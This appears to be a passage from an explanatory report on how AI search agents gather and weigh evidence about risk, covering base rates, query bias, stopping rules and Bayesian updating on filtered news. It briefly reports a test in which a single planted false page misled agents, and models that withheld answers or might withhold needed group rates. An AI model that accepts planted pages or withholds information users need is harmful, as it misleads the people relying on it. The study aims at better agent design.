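All this would be unnecessary if a model could recall good base rates from its training. *OPENESTIMATE* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) tested six models, without a search tool, on 178 statistics calculated from datasets on health, jobs and company finance. To make recall unlikely, the researchers filtered most of the data by up to three randomly chosen conditions. One question was about the average weight of US adults with diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. Each model answered with a probability distribution.

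The researchers compared these answers with estimates from a few cases drawn at random from the same group. They concluded that a model's answer was about as accurate as an estimate from five cases. OpenAI's o4-mini came closer to the truth than a five-case sample on 74% of the health questions, 51% of the finance questions and 37% of the jobs questions. It came closer than a 30-case sample on 38%, 51% and 9%, respectively. Its answers were more useful when combined with data, improving the estimate from a five-case sample about 70% of the time. This suggests that a model's memory can supplement limited evidence, much as the broad class did in the tourist example.

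For rare harms, however, five cases help very little, because five random visitors to the invented city would include no victim 99.95% of the time. The questions were also mostly about averages such as weight and salary, so the results don't show how well models recall a risk of 1 in 10,000.

Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, put 400 similar questions to 11 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They asked for an estimate and a range that should contain the true value 95% of the time. The ranges contained it only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and how much reasoning it did. Stronger models gave better estimates, with a median error of about 23% of the true value for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 90% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. More reasoning did not consistently help.

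The overconfidence was regular enough to correct. Hobor and colleagues took questions with known answers, measured how large a model's errors were relative to the width of its ranges, and widened its other ranges accordingly. Most of the widened ranges then contained the truth close to 95% of the time. The method needs at least 15 questions with known answers for each model and subject, so a developer could apply it in advance, but an agent could not apply it to a single unfamiliar question.

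Correcting the estimates themselves would be harder, because they don't all err in the same direction. On questions from a US health survey, the models in this study gave a median answer of 18% when the true median was 40%. But Renda and colleagues found a tendency to overestimate in all three of their subject areas, including health. A rule such as "halve whatever the model remembers" would improve some of these answers and worsen others.

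Searching did not reliably help either. In a small follow-up, Hobor and colleagues let four models make up to five web searches per question, on up to 25 questions from each dataset. Claude Sonnet 4.5's median error rose by 140% and Gemini 3 Pro's by 77%. GPT-5.2's fell by about half, but on so few questions that this could be chance. Hobor and colleagues suggest that search disrupts models that already know a subject well. This is doubtful for Claude Sonnet, whose median error without search on the full set was about 80% of the true value. Another possible cause is that the exact statistics had never been published, so the models found figures for a slightly different group or year and relied on them. If so, the remedy is the fourth step of the procedure, in which the agent writes down what each figure covers.

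Asking a second model is a poor substitute for looking up the rate. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast the answers to 568 yes-or-no questions from the prediction website Metaculus. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Some correlation is inevitable, because when an event with a true chance of 10% happens, every good forecaster errs in the same direction. But the models also shared a bias toward "yes", each overestimating its probability by an average of 7 to 14 percentage points. On a question about danger, "yes" usually means that the harm happens.

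Spiro also reports that the models' errors resembled those of human forecasters, and suggests that the models learned people's biases from what people write. That would fit the idea that reporting bias reaches a model through its training as well as its searches, but the evidence is thin. Across five subject areas, the models' average bias had a correlation of 0.87 with the bias of human forecasts from before ChatGPT's release. With only five areas, that correlation could be chance (p = 0.053), and the correlation with later human forecasts was −0.28. On health questions, the models overestimated by 12 points, while the earlier human forecasts were nearly unbiased.

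### Whether models use a base rate once they have it

Finding the base rate helps only if the model uses it. *CogBias* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which GPT-4 neglected base rates about as often as people do. Recent models do much better when the problem states the numbers. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, gave five models problems that stated a base rate and the accuracy of a test. In one version, 1% of cases have a condition, and the test detects 90% of these but gives a false alarm in 10% of the others. Out of 10,000 cases, the test gives 90 true alarms and 990 false ones, so only 8.3% of alarms are correct. The models, which included GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, came very close to the correct answers across a range of base rates.

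Even Qwen3-8B, a small Chinese model, could do the arithmetic. But when Jhang embedded similar numbers in a story, Qwen3-8B's answers were off by an average of 30 percentage points, and GPT-4o mini's by 11. Each average comes from only four problems, and both models are small and did not use extended reasoning. Still, an agent's context is more like the story than the table, with the base rate somewhere in the middle of several long pages. As a precaution, the agent can, with little effort, write the base rate on a separate line, preferably as a count such as "200 in 2 million visits". *CogBias* cites evidence that such counts reduce base-rate neglect in both people and models.

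Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, tested how models use base rates they supply themselves. They told GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet that a man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. Each model estimated the chance that the man was the doctor, then estimated it again after learning that the man (or, in other runs, the woman) had performed surgery. It also estimated how often doctors and nurses perform surgery. From these answers, the researchers calculated what the second estimate should have been, and both models came close to it.

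This is weaker evidence than it seems. In at least 99% of runs, the models said that nurses never perform surgery. If that is true, whoever operated must be the doctor, so the models could get the right answer without using a base rate. Incident reports are rarely so conclusive, so the base rate matters much more when an agent weighs them.

In a second part of the study, the models judged a person who said that a man who had performed surgery was more likely to be a doctor than a woman who had done the same. On a scale from 1 to 7, GPT-4o's median rating of the statement was 2 for both accuracy and fairness, and Claude's was 1 for both. Vitali and Banaji call this hypocrisy, because the models had just used similar reasoning about a pilot and a flight attendant. But if only doctors perform surgery, the man and the woman are both certainly doctors, and the statement is false. The low fairness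 ratings still raise a concern for risk questions, which the study did not test. A model that considers it unfair to mention differences between groups might withhold a rate by age, sex or district that the user needs.

Telling the model to start from the base rate may not solve these problems. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, compared 37 instructions with a plain request for a forecast, using four models from 2024 and 100 yes-or-no questions about events. An instruction to find the historical frequency of similar events and adjust it for the case at hand improved the Brier score by 0.011, from a typical level of about 0.21. A prompt to reason in frequencies improved it by 0.014. Both gains were statistically significant in a simpler analysis, but not in the main one, which allowed for differences between questions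 and models. Asking for several reference classes had no clear effect.

Telling the models to use Bayesian reasoning made their forecasts worse by 0.030, a significant result in both analyses. It also made the forecasts more extreme: they were 20 percentage points from 50% on average, compared with 13 for the plain request. The models apparently became more confident without having better information. In a second experiment, Schoenegger and colleagues combined the more promising instructions and added two reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini, but no combination reliably improved the forecasts.

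These models had no search tool, so when told to begin with the historical frequency, they could only recall or guess it. Some forecasting agents that can search are now told to establish this outside view first. They can find an actual count and denominator if their queries are designed to look for them.

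## Searching without collecting only the alarming side

An agent that has found a base rate will still read incident reports, and its own choices affect which ones. Even if the web held as many calm accounts of a city as alarming ones, the agent could read mostly alarming ones because of how it words its queries, how the search tool orders the results, which pages it opens and when it stops searching.

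### Query wording

People tend to put their expectations into their search queries. Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, report 21 studies with 9,906 participants on topics including crime rates, bitcoin and the health effects of caffeine. In the first study, people stated their beliefs about six topics and wrote a query for each. The share of queries that leaned to one side ranged from 9% on crime rates to 34% on the economic effects of coronavirus. The lean tended to match the writer's belief, though the correlations were only 0.13 to 0.24. Few people seem to do this on purpose. In a similar study about foods, 8% said they had wanted to confirm what they believed.

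Leung and Urminsky then randomly assigned people to search Google for one side of a topic, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad". Afterwards the two groups' beliefs differed on all six topics, by 0.29 standard deviations for crime rates and 1.39 for nuclear energy. People who saw identical results under different queries ended up with similar beliefs, so the search results caused the difference. In a later study, 52% of students who had searched for caffeine's benefits chose a caffeinated drink over a decaffeinated one, compared with 36% of those who had searched for its risks.

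Asking people to correct for this themselves had limited success. In one study, a second search did not weaken the link between people's beliefs before and after searching, although only 130 people took part. In another study, some participants considered before searching how the opposite query might have changed their beliefs. This roughly halved the gap in beliefs between those who searched for benefits and those who searched for risks, from 1.67 to 0.87 points on a seven-point scale. The remaining gap was probably because these people still saw pages from only one side and had to guess what the others said.

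Broader search results changed users' beliefs without any extra effort on their part. Leung and Urminsky built a search engine that alternated the results for the user's own query with results for "caffeine health risks and benefits". Its users came to see caffeine more favourably than people who saw only the results for their own query, and found the results just as relevant and useful. The experiments measured changes in belief, not accuracy. Broader results can also backfire where misinformation is common, since they may expose people to it who would otherwise have missed it.

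One of these experiments suggests that ordinary queries about a possible hazard are already biased toward alarming results. People who saw the results for their own caffeine queries ended up roughly as negative about caffeine as people who saw results for "caffeine health risks".

A user can bias an agent's searches. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed 171,264 conversations that 613 people donated from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. About 80% of the terms in the agents' first queries had appeared earlier in the conversation, so a user's remark about a friend being robbed could affect a search several messages later. The agents also made their queries more specific with each round by adding places, dates and names.

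But unlike the people in these experiments, an agent can run the opposite query instead of imagining the results. It may also respond better to instructions. Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, gave models three numbers that fit a hidden rule and let them test other triples. A model that sees 2-4-6 and guesses "even numbers rising by two" can keep testing triples like 8-10-12 without learning that any rising numbers fit. Instructions to try opposites, or to track a second rule covering everything the first excluded, raised the average success rate from 42% to 56% among models that reasoned at length before answering, but helped much less among models that didn't. The game also gave a reliable yes or no after every test, which web pages do not.

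### Result order and starting beliefs

Xiao and Yu's experiments showed how much the order of search results can matter. They used a search harness, which is software that gives every agent the same documents, tools and limits. In one of its fictional worlds, the agent has to find out who directed the Stellenbrook Symposium in 2003. The first page of results always contains a document naming Ines Ashdown (the right answer), one naming Maren Morrow (the wrong one) and an unrelated one, each with a nine-word snippet. Only the order of the Ashdown and Morrow documents changes. The agent may use its tools three times, so after one search it can open at most two documents.

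Order mattered far more under this limit than when the models received all the evidence in full. The effect during active search was smallest in GLM-5, at 7.6 percentage points, but that model declined to choose an answer in 89% of trials, so the result doesn't show that it judged the evidence well.

In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), agents chose from a randomly ordered list, and most models favoured the early positions only slightly, and less than people did. Order may matter more when a search agent can open only a few results and has to answer from those.

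Earlier searches can also keep an agent on one line of inquiry. Xiao and Yu started some agents with a record of ten searches that had led nowhere, and others with an equally long record of irrelevant searches. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next switched to a productive line of search in 87% of trials after the irrelevant record, but in only 23.5% after the record of failed searches. The failed searches lowered the switching rate of seven other models by 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points and didn't affect MiniMax M2.5. Describing the earlier work as another assistant's made no detectable difference. If this carries over to risk questions, an agent that has run ten searches on robberies won't necessarily solve the problem by handing its notes to a second agent, which may need to start without them.

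A user's suggestion influences a model partly by changing its search queries. When the user proposed a wrong name, the share of GPT-5.6 Luna's queries containing that name rose from 14% to 79%. The share of its searches that returned mostly documents supporting the wrong answer rose from 40% to 84%. The search tool matched keywords, so repeating the name would bring up such documents whether or not the model believed the suggestion. Including the word "dangerous" in a query could likewise bring up mostly alarming documents.

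Xiao and Yu tried two instructions as remedies on six models that had received a wrong suggestion. The first was to search for evidence against the leading hypothesis before answering, and the second was to read at least one source for each candidate answer. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Model | Seek contrary evidence: opened it | Seek contrary evidence: answered correctly | Read both sides: opened contrary evidence | Read both sides: answered correctly |
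|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +34.0 | +30.0 | +20.0 | +16.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +39.5 | +40.0 | +21.0 | +21.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | +22.5 | +23.0 | +4.0 | +1.5 |
| GLM-5 | +1.5 | +30.1 | +0.5 | +11.2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +7.0 | −10.5 | +4.0 | −12.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |

The two GPT models had been missing the contrary evidence, so finding it helped them. GLM-5 already opened it in about three-quarters of trials, and the instructions seem to have improved how it evaluated what it read. MiniMax also usually opened the contrary evidence, but the instructions made its answers worse, and it is unclear why.

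An agent can open a document with the right answer and still not know to trust it. In these worlds, three documents supported each answer, and the agent had to recognize that firsthand records from the time were better evidence than later attributions. Similarly, an agent can't learn how common robberies are by reading five accounts of robberies and five of pleasant weekends.

A more structural remedy is to keep searches separate until each has collected some evidence. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system in *Explore Before Committing* that proposes up to five directions, searches each in a separate branch with a limited budget, and then compares the evidence. On FutureX, a test of forecasting questions, it raised the score of the model DeepSeek-V3.2 from 44.7 to 53.9. Running five ordinary searches and choosing the most confident one scored 52.2, so most of the gain may come from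 searching several times, and a smaller part from giving each search its own direction.

### Which pages the agent opens

The agent chooses from a short list of results that its search tool has already skewed. Amani and colleagues found that the tools returned an average of about 5 to 14 results per query, depending on the platform. Reddit and YouTube were the most common sources in ChatGPT's and Grok's results but were absent from Claude's. Two agents with the same query could therefore get very different proportions of forum posts, which people often write after a bad experience.

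A source's name can also influence which results an agent chooses. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) reports that agents favour some sources over others even when the items meet the user's request equally well and position is controlled for. On a risk question, this would help if the agent preferred official statistics, but it could bring in more crime stories if the agent preferred well-known newspapers.

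An agent that skims search results without opening any may absorb the alarm in the headlines and miss details that would moderate it. In *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models* (2026), the framing of Chinese news headlines changed how severe four models judged the events to be. Adding the article's text reduced this bias by 54% to 80%.

Agents also tend to accept answers that a page states outright. *DRNOISE* (2026) tests them on 100 questions that require combining several records, such as which supplier had a valid safety certificate and delivered every shipment on time. When the researchers added one ordinary-looking page that stated a wrong answer, leaving all the true records in place, accuracy fell from 96% to 26% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and from 89% to 1% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. The agents often retrieved true records but still accepted the false page, and instructions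 to verify claims helped only partly.

The added pages were false, whereas most incident reports are true, so the test doesn't measure reporting bias. But a base rate has the same disadvantage as the answers in this test, because an agent has to assemble it from a count and a denominator, while an article headed "Europe's most dangerous cities" states its conclusion in one line.

### When the agent stops

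An agent's rule for when to stop searching can skew its sample even if it chooses every page at random. Suppose half of the relevant pages are alarming, and the agent reads them one at a time until alarming pages outnumber reassuring ones or it has read five. It first reaches an alarming majority after one page in 1/2 of searches, after three in 1/8, and after five in 1/16, so 11/16 of its searches, or 69%, end with an alarming majority. If it always read five pages, only 50% would.

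Real agents stop searching both too early and too late. *DoGBench* (2026) cites a test called SeekBench, in which trained search agents answered before they had enough evidence in 76.5% of runs. In *DRNOISE*, agents that accepted the false answer tended to search less.

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) studied the opposite failure in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* by giving agents a search tool that returned irrelevant text. The agents whose judgments they recorded called these results useless 97% to 100% of the time but mostly kept searching. After five useless results in a row, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered only one of 284 questions on its own. When the software forced it to answer at that point, it got 114 right.

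Writing the rule into the prompt had only a partial effect. The agents reliably stopped in line with their own judgments only when the software enforced the rule by removing every option except answering. A stated limit on tool use made the smaller models stop, but mostly when they reached the limit. When the researchers doubled it, these models made roughly twice as many searches with the failing tool but got no more answers right. Developers should therefore put a stopping rule in the software that runs the agent.

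The stopping rule could depend on new information instead of a fixed number of pages. The controller in *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate* (2026) stops an agent mainly when many rounds in a row have brought almost no new documents. This is a weaker rule for questions about danger, because new crime stories appear every day in a large city, and the agent could keep finding them without learning anything more about the crime rate. A fixed number of pages is cruder, but an alarming page can't change how many pages the agent reads.

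### Correcting for what the agent chose to read

After a search, developers can also correct for skew in what the agent read. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, propose Causal Evidence Selection Correction (CESS), which relies on an idea from survey statistics. If a survey is half as likely to reach people in one group as in another, each answer from that group should count twice as much.

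In an invented example, four of ten pages about a city are alarming and score +1, and six are reassuring and score −1, so the average is −0.2. An agent opens five of the pages, and CESS estimates the average of all ten.

1. **Fix the candidate pool.** The developer lists every page available for the question before the search begins. Here the pool has N = 10 pages.
2. **Predict every page's score.** A model predicts the scores from information available before the search, such as titles. The average prediction covers pages that the agent never opens. Suppose the titles here reveal nothing, so every prediction is 0.
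3. **Log the probabilities.** For each page opened, the software records p, the probability of selecting that page in that round, and s, the probability that the search would get as far as that round. Suppose that in each round the agent selects any given alarming page with probability 1/5 and any given reassuring page with probability 1/30. It may select the same page twice, and it always completes five rounds, so s = 1.
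4. **Weight what the agent read.** For each page opened, CESS takes the actual score minus the predicted one and divides it by N × p × s. It adds up the results, divides by the maximum number of rounds, and adds the average prediction.
5. **Shrink the correction.** CESS keeps only part of the correction, because a few rarely selected pages can otherwise dominate it. It also keeps the estimate between −1 and +1.

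In a typical search, the agent opens four alarming pages and one reassuring page, and their unweighted average score is +0.6. Each alarming page has a weight of 1/(10 × 1/5) = 0.5, and the reassuring page has a weight of 1/(10 × 1/30) = 3. The weighted estimate is therefore (4 × 0.5 − 3)/5 = −0.2, which equals the pool's true average.

Other searches give less accurate estimates. If all five pages are alarming, which happens in about a third of searches, the estimate is +0.5. If two are reassuring, it is −0.9. Keeping only half of the correction, a form of shrinkage, reduces this variation but adds some bias. It changes these estimates to +0.25 and −0.45, which are both closer to the truth, but it also moves the typical estimate from −0.2 to −0.1.

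The weighting fails if the agent cannot reach some pages, because no page it reads can represent them. CESS then gives an interval. Suppose two of the six reassuring pages are behind a paywall. The other eight average 0, and the missing two could both be −1 or both be +1, so the average of all ten lies between −0.2 and +0.2.

Xiao and colleagues tested the method on 200 medical questions from MS2, a collection of systematic reviews. For these questions, the score reflected whether each study found that a treatment increased or decreased an outcome. They also tested it on 36 debatable claims with Open Deep Research, a publicly available agent, counting the first two documents it selected. The table shows the average error and how much the estimate changed when the order of results switched from supporting-first to opposing-first. Scores run from −1 to +1, and lower values are better for both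 measures in the table.

| Estimate | MS2: error | MS2: change with order | Public agent: error | Public agent: change with order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of documents read | 0.174 | 0.245 | 0.573 | 0.585 |
| Prediction alone | 0.257 | 0 | 0.240 | 0 |
| CESS | 0.158 | 0.148 | 0.229 | 0.075 |

CESS reduced the error by 9% on MS2 and by 60% with the public agent, compared with averaging the documents read. Most of the 60% reduction came from the predictions, which did almost as well alone. Even with CESS, the estimate for the public agent fell in the wrong category (positive, negative or neutral) 31% of the time. A longer test on the same kind of claims included a simpler method, which moved the average of the documents read three-quarters of the way toward the average for other questions. It had a lower error than CESS (0.243 compared with 0.310) but was more sensitive to the order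 of results.

CESS also can't show which search method produces the more skewed reading. If it works, two methods applied to the same pool get the same estimate, which removes the difference a developer would want to measure. To compare the methods, the developer has to run both on the same questions and compare the uncorrected averages.

CESS would be difficult to use on the live web. The researchers replaced the public agent's search tool with one that drew documents from a fixed set, where each document's probability of being selected was known. An ordinary agent doesn't record these probabilities and has no chance of reaching most web pages, so an interval covering the whole web would be too wide to be useful.

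Even a perfect correction recovers only the average of the pool, so if the pool exaggerates the danger, the corrected estimate will too. In the invented city, 100 accounts describe attacks and 40 describe peaceful trips. If each attack scores +1 and each peaceful trip −1, the pool averages +0.43. An agent that read only accounts of attacks could use CESS to correct its estimate from +1 to +0.43, but this would still overstate the danger, because very few visitors are attacked. Correcting that requires information about how likely people are to publish each kind of account.

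### A search routine

The routine below combines the remedies an agent can apply during an ordinary search. Researchers have tested several of its parts separately, but not the whole routine.

1. **Write the queries before opening any page.** Include a statistical query in the language of official tables, a neutral query such as "CITY tourist safety", and an opposing pair such as "CITY dangerous for tourists" and "CITY safe for tourists". The pair should differ only in the word that gives the direction.
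2. **Run the queries separately.** Start with the statistical one. Keep the results of each query out of the context in which the agent handles the others, and compare them only at the end.
3. **Open a fixed number of pages per query.** For the statistical query, choose the pages most likely to contain a count or a denominator. For the others, let the software draw three of the first ten results at random. Each result then has the same 30% chance, so the agent doesn't need weights to estimate the average of that list.
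4. **Stop at the fixed number.** With four queries and three pages each, that is twelve pages. Allow one extra round only for a reason set in advance, such as a missing denominator, and never because the pages so far seem alarming or reassuring. The software should enforce the limit.
5. **Log what the agent did not open.** Record each query, every result it returned, and whether the agent opened it. For unopened results, note the publisher, the apparent direction of the title, and the reason for leaving it, such as the random draw, a paywall or an error.

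Random selection has a cost, since it will sometimes pick a poor page over a good one. A developer could remove spam and copies before the draw, using rules that ignore whether a page is alarming. (Several outlets repeating one story also need separate treatment when the agent weighs the evidence.)

The log can show whether the agent favored alarming results. Suppose it opened 12 of 40 results and 9 of those 12 were alarming, but only 8 of the 28 unopened titles look alarming. That is 75% of the pages it read and 29% of the rest, so its reading was probably skewed. It can open a few more of the remaining results or tell the user about the imbalance. The log also helps a developer investigate a wrong answer. Amani and colleagues found that agents often rely on search results they never cite, and a list of citations would leave those out.

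The agent shouldn't treat the balance between the opposing queries as evidence about the risk, because the routine gives each side three pages whether the city is very safe or very dangerous. The rate itself has to come from the statistical query. The agent can then use the opposing pages to learn where and when attacks happen and to whom, which may be good reasons to adjust the rate.

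## Updating on reports that were published because they were alarming

An agent that has a base rate and a few incident reports must decide how far the reports should move its estimate. Even if every report is true and relevant, an agent that takes each one at face value will overestimate the risk, since people wrote about these events because they were alarming.

*Filtered Evidence*, a topic page on the reasoning forum LessWrong, defines filtered evidence as evidence that someone selected because it supports or opposes a hypothesis. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (Yudkowsky, 2007) illustrates the problem with a "clever arguer" whose job is to sell you a box that may contain a diamond. The arguer must tell the truth but can choose which facts to mention. They point out that the box has a blue stamp, which is real evidence because blue stamps are more common on boxes with diamonds than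 on empty ones. But if boxes have enough features, the arguer can always find some that suggest a diamond, and a listener who updates on each in turn will end up believing whatever the arguer wants.

Yudkowsky then gives a simpler case that allows exact calculation. A coin comes up heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, and both are equally likely at the start. Someone flips it ten times and tells you that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. The probability that the coin favours heads could now be almost anything, depending on how the speaker chose which flips to mention:

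- If the speaker had decided in advance to report those three flips, whatever they showed, then three heads are eight times as likely from the coin that favours heads. The probability is 8/9, or 89%.
- If the speaker picks three heads at random whenever there are at least three, all you learn is that there were at least three. The chance of that is 99.7% for one coin and 70% for the other, so the probability is only 59%.
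- If the speaker reports every head, the other seven flips were tails, and the probability is 1/17, or 6%.

Crime news is most like the speaker who picks out three heads, since almost any large city can supply a few robberies.

### The rule

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, is simplest with odds. A probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. To update, the agent multiplies its odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other:

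new odds = old odds × P(agent finds these reports | higher risk) / P(agent finds these reports | lower risk)

The usual mistake is to update on "these events happened" instead of "the agent finds these reports". *Ignorability in Statistical and Probabilistic Inference* (2011) describes this as ignoring the difference between observing an event and the event occurring.

Grünwald and Halpern's *Updating Probabilities* examines when it is safe to update on a reported fact alone, ignoring how it came to be reported. One of its examples is the Monty Hall puzzle. A car is behind one of three doors, and you choose door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 and reveals a goat. If you update only on the fact that the car isn't behind door 3, doors 1 and 2 seem equally likely. But the host had to open door 3 if the car was behind door 2, whereas if it was behind door 1, he would have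 opened door 3 only half the time, assuming he chooses at random when he can. Door 2 is therefore twice as likely as door 1 to hide the car.

Ignoring how reports were selected is safe under a condition called coarsening at random, which requires the chance of receiving a piece of information to be the same under every possibility consistent with it. Grünwald and Halpern show that this condition holds "rather infrequently". News about danger rarely meets a similar requirement, because an attack is much more likely than a peaceful visit to lead to a published account.

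### Five robbery stories

Suppose another city has a million visitors a year, and the agent is comparing the hypothesis that robbers target 1 in 10,000 visitors with the hypothesis that they target 1 in 100,000. Based on similar cities, it gives the higher rate a probability of 20%. Half of the robberies lead to a story the agent can find. It searches and finds at least five stories, each about a different robbery.

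The expected number of stories is the number of visitors times the robbery rate times the reporting probability, or 1,000,000 × 1/10,000 × 1/2 = 50 at the higher rate and 5 at the lower one. The actual number varies by chance. If robberies are independent, it follows a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of exactly k stories when μ are expected is e^(−μ) × μ^k / k!. The chance of at least five stories is 1 minus the sum of the probabilities for zero to four. It is almost exactly 1 at the higher rate and 0.56 at the lower rate.

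The likelihood ratio is therefore 1/0.56, or 1.8. The odds rise from 0.25 to 0.45, and the agent's belief in the higher rate rises from 20% to 31%.

Now suppose the agent ignores how the stories reached it. It assumes that a robbery is three times as likely in a dangerous city as in a safe one, and treats each story as an independent signal with a likelihood ratio of 3. Five stories multiply the odds by 3⁵ = 243, raising its probability that the city is dangerous to 98%.

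The agent can detect this error by checking that its average belief after the search, weighted by the probability of each result, equals its belief before the search. Before searching, it should put the chance of finding at least five stories at 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.56, or 65%. If it finds them, its belief should rise to 31%, and if it doesn't, its belief should fall almost to zero. The weighted average is 20%, the same as its starting belief. If the agent would instead jump to 98% after finding five stories, its average would be at least 64%, so it would in effect have tripled its estimate before reading anything.

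Discounting the stories entirely would also be a mistake. Yudkowsky warns against using selection as an excuse to dismiss any unwelcome evidence, and here the correct ratio is 1.8, not 1. It also grows quickly if the agent looks for more robberies and finds them:

| Different robberies found | Chance at the higher rate | Chance at the lower rate | Likelihood ratio | Belief in the higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
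| At least 1 | about 1 | 0.993 | 1.007 | 20% |
| At least 5 | about 1 | 0.56 | 1.8 | 31% |
| At least 10 | about 1 | 0.032 | 31 | 89% |
| At least 15 | about 1 | 0.0002 | 4,400 | 99.9% |

A full count would be decisive. If the agent knows it has found every reported robbery for the year, and there are n of them, the likelihood ratio is 10ⁿ × e^(−45). This favours the lower rate up to a count of 19 and the higher rate from 20. Five reported robberies in total would favour the lower rate by hundreds of trillions to one. Real evidence is never that strong, because the reporting probability is partly a guess and one gang can commit many robberies. Still, the same five stories that are slightly alarming when they are the first five of an unknown number should be very reassuring when the agent knows they are the complete list.

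An agent that stops after a fixed number of pages learns only a minimum number of robberies. To get a full count, it needs a separate search, perhaps of a local newspaper's archive. Even one month can be enough. If visitors are spread evenly over the year, the agent should expect about 4.2 stories a month at the higher rate and 0.42 at the lower one. Finding exactly four would raise its belief in the higher rate from 20% to 98%, and finding none would lower it to 0.6%. The agent has to choose the month before looking at any stories, because choosing one for its crime wave would reintroduce the selection bias.

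Hearing from both sides is a weaker remedy. Yudkowsky notes that courts rely on two opposed sides to bring out all the evidence, which works almost as well as one curious investigator when there are only two possible answers, but a robbery rate has many possible values.

### When the reporting probability is unknown

The agent will rarely have a figure like "half of robberies reach the news", and the studies of suicide coverage suggest it can't use one from another country. The table shows how the robbery example changes with the reporting probability when the agent again finds at least five stories.

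| Reporting probability | Stories expected at the higher rate | Stories expected at the lower rate | Likelihood ratio | Belief in the higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 1 | 265 | 99% |
| 20% | 20 | 2 | 19 | 83% |
| 50% | 50 | 5 | 1.8 | 31% |
| 80% | 80 | 8 | 1.1 | 22% |

Five robbery stories are more alarming where newspapers ignore most robberies, because there must have been many more robberies than stories. Where newspapers cover nearly all robberies, five stories would probably appear even in the safer city. An agent that discounts all crime news by the same amount will therefore overcorrect in some places and undercorrect in others.

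If the agent knows only that the reporting probability is between 20% and 80%, it should report that its belief in the higher rate could be anywhere from 22% to 83%. It can also give a single figure by assigning a probability to each value. If 20%, 50% and 80% are equally likely, the agent should average the chance of finding five stories across the three values, which gives about 1 under the higher rate and 0.50 under the lower one. It should then update once, which gives 33%. Averaging the three final beliefs would give 45%, which is wrong because finding five stories also makes a low reporting probability less likely.

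The reporting probability may also depend on the rate itself, because robberies are bigger news where they are rare. If newspapers cover every robbery in the safer city and one in ten in the more dangerous one, both hypotheses predict ten stories, and even a full count of the stories can't distinguish them. But the lower rate implies only about ten robberies a year, so reports of 50 different robberies in a year would practically rule it out, however newspapers choose what to cover.

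The agent can estimate the reporting probability by comparing two lists of incidents. Suppose a newspaper covered 30 robberies of visitors last year, a travel forum described 20, and 12 appear in both. The newspaper covered 12 of the forum's 20 cases, so its reporting probability is about 60%, and the total number of robberies is about 30/0.6 = 50. This assumes the two lists are independent. If violent robberies are more likely than minor ones to reach both, the overlap will be too large and the true total will be above 50.

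Sometimes a wide range of possible probabilities is enough for a decision. *Updating beliefs with incomplete observations* considers the Monty Hall puzzle when you don't know how the host chooses between two doors that both hide goats. Suppose you have picked door 1 and he opens door 2. If he always opens door 3 when he has the choice, the car must be behind door 3. If he always opens door 2, the car is equally likely to be behind door 1 or door 3. The chance that it is behind door 3 is therefore between 1/2 and 1, so switching is never worse than staying. Similarly, a traveller who would accept a robbery risk of 1 in 10,000 doesn't need to know whether the true figure is 1 in 100,000.

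### Counting events instead of articles

If all five stories are about one robbery, the agent has learned only that at least one robbery happened. That is almost certain at either rate, so the agent's belief should stay at 20%. The agent should keep a list of events, with a date, place and victim for each, and attach every article to the event it describes.

Models often treat repetition as confirmation. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) tested 12 models on sets of five web pages about invented subjects. In 100 of the sets, every page traced back to the same weak source, such as an anonymous forum post whose writer admitted to guessing. Seven models presented the claim as established in 29% to 96% of these cases. The other five, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, did so in at most 5%, and still accepted 79% to 100% of claims that had independent support. But when the pages had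 the same neutral wording and only the links between them revealed a shared origin, just three models responded strongly to the difference between shared and independent sourcing.

A model can recognize that two reports share an origin and still count them as independent evidence. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* with medical papers, several of which may report on the same clinical trial. GPT-5.5 correctly identified which of two papers came from a new trial in all ten attempts for each of three treatments. But when separately asked to weigh the evidence, it counted another paper from the original trial as independent support in all five attempts for each treatment. In two later cases, an instruction to group papers by trial reduced this error from four attempts in five to none. An agent answering a question about a drug could easily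 make the same mistake with two papers on one trial's side effects.

*LaunderBench* also suggests that the agent should explicitly record its conclusion about shared sources. The model with the most errors still erred in 22 of 30 cases when given a map of which page cited which, but in none when given the conclusion that the pages shared a weak origin.

Grouping records incorrectly can give them too much or too little weight. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and Wang, 2026) varied how records were grouped for six publicly available models. Splitting records that belonged together increased their effect on the models' answers by 10 to 33 percentage points, and merging records that belonged apart reduced it by 9 to 32 points. For a risk question, wrongly merging reports of two robberies at the same station could make the city look safer than it is.

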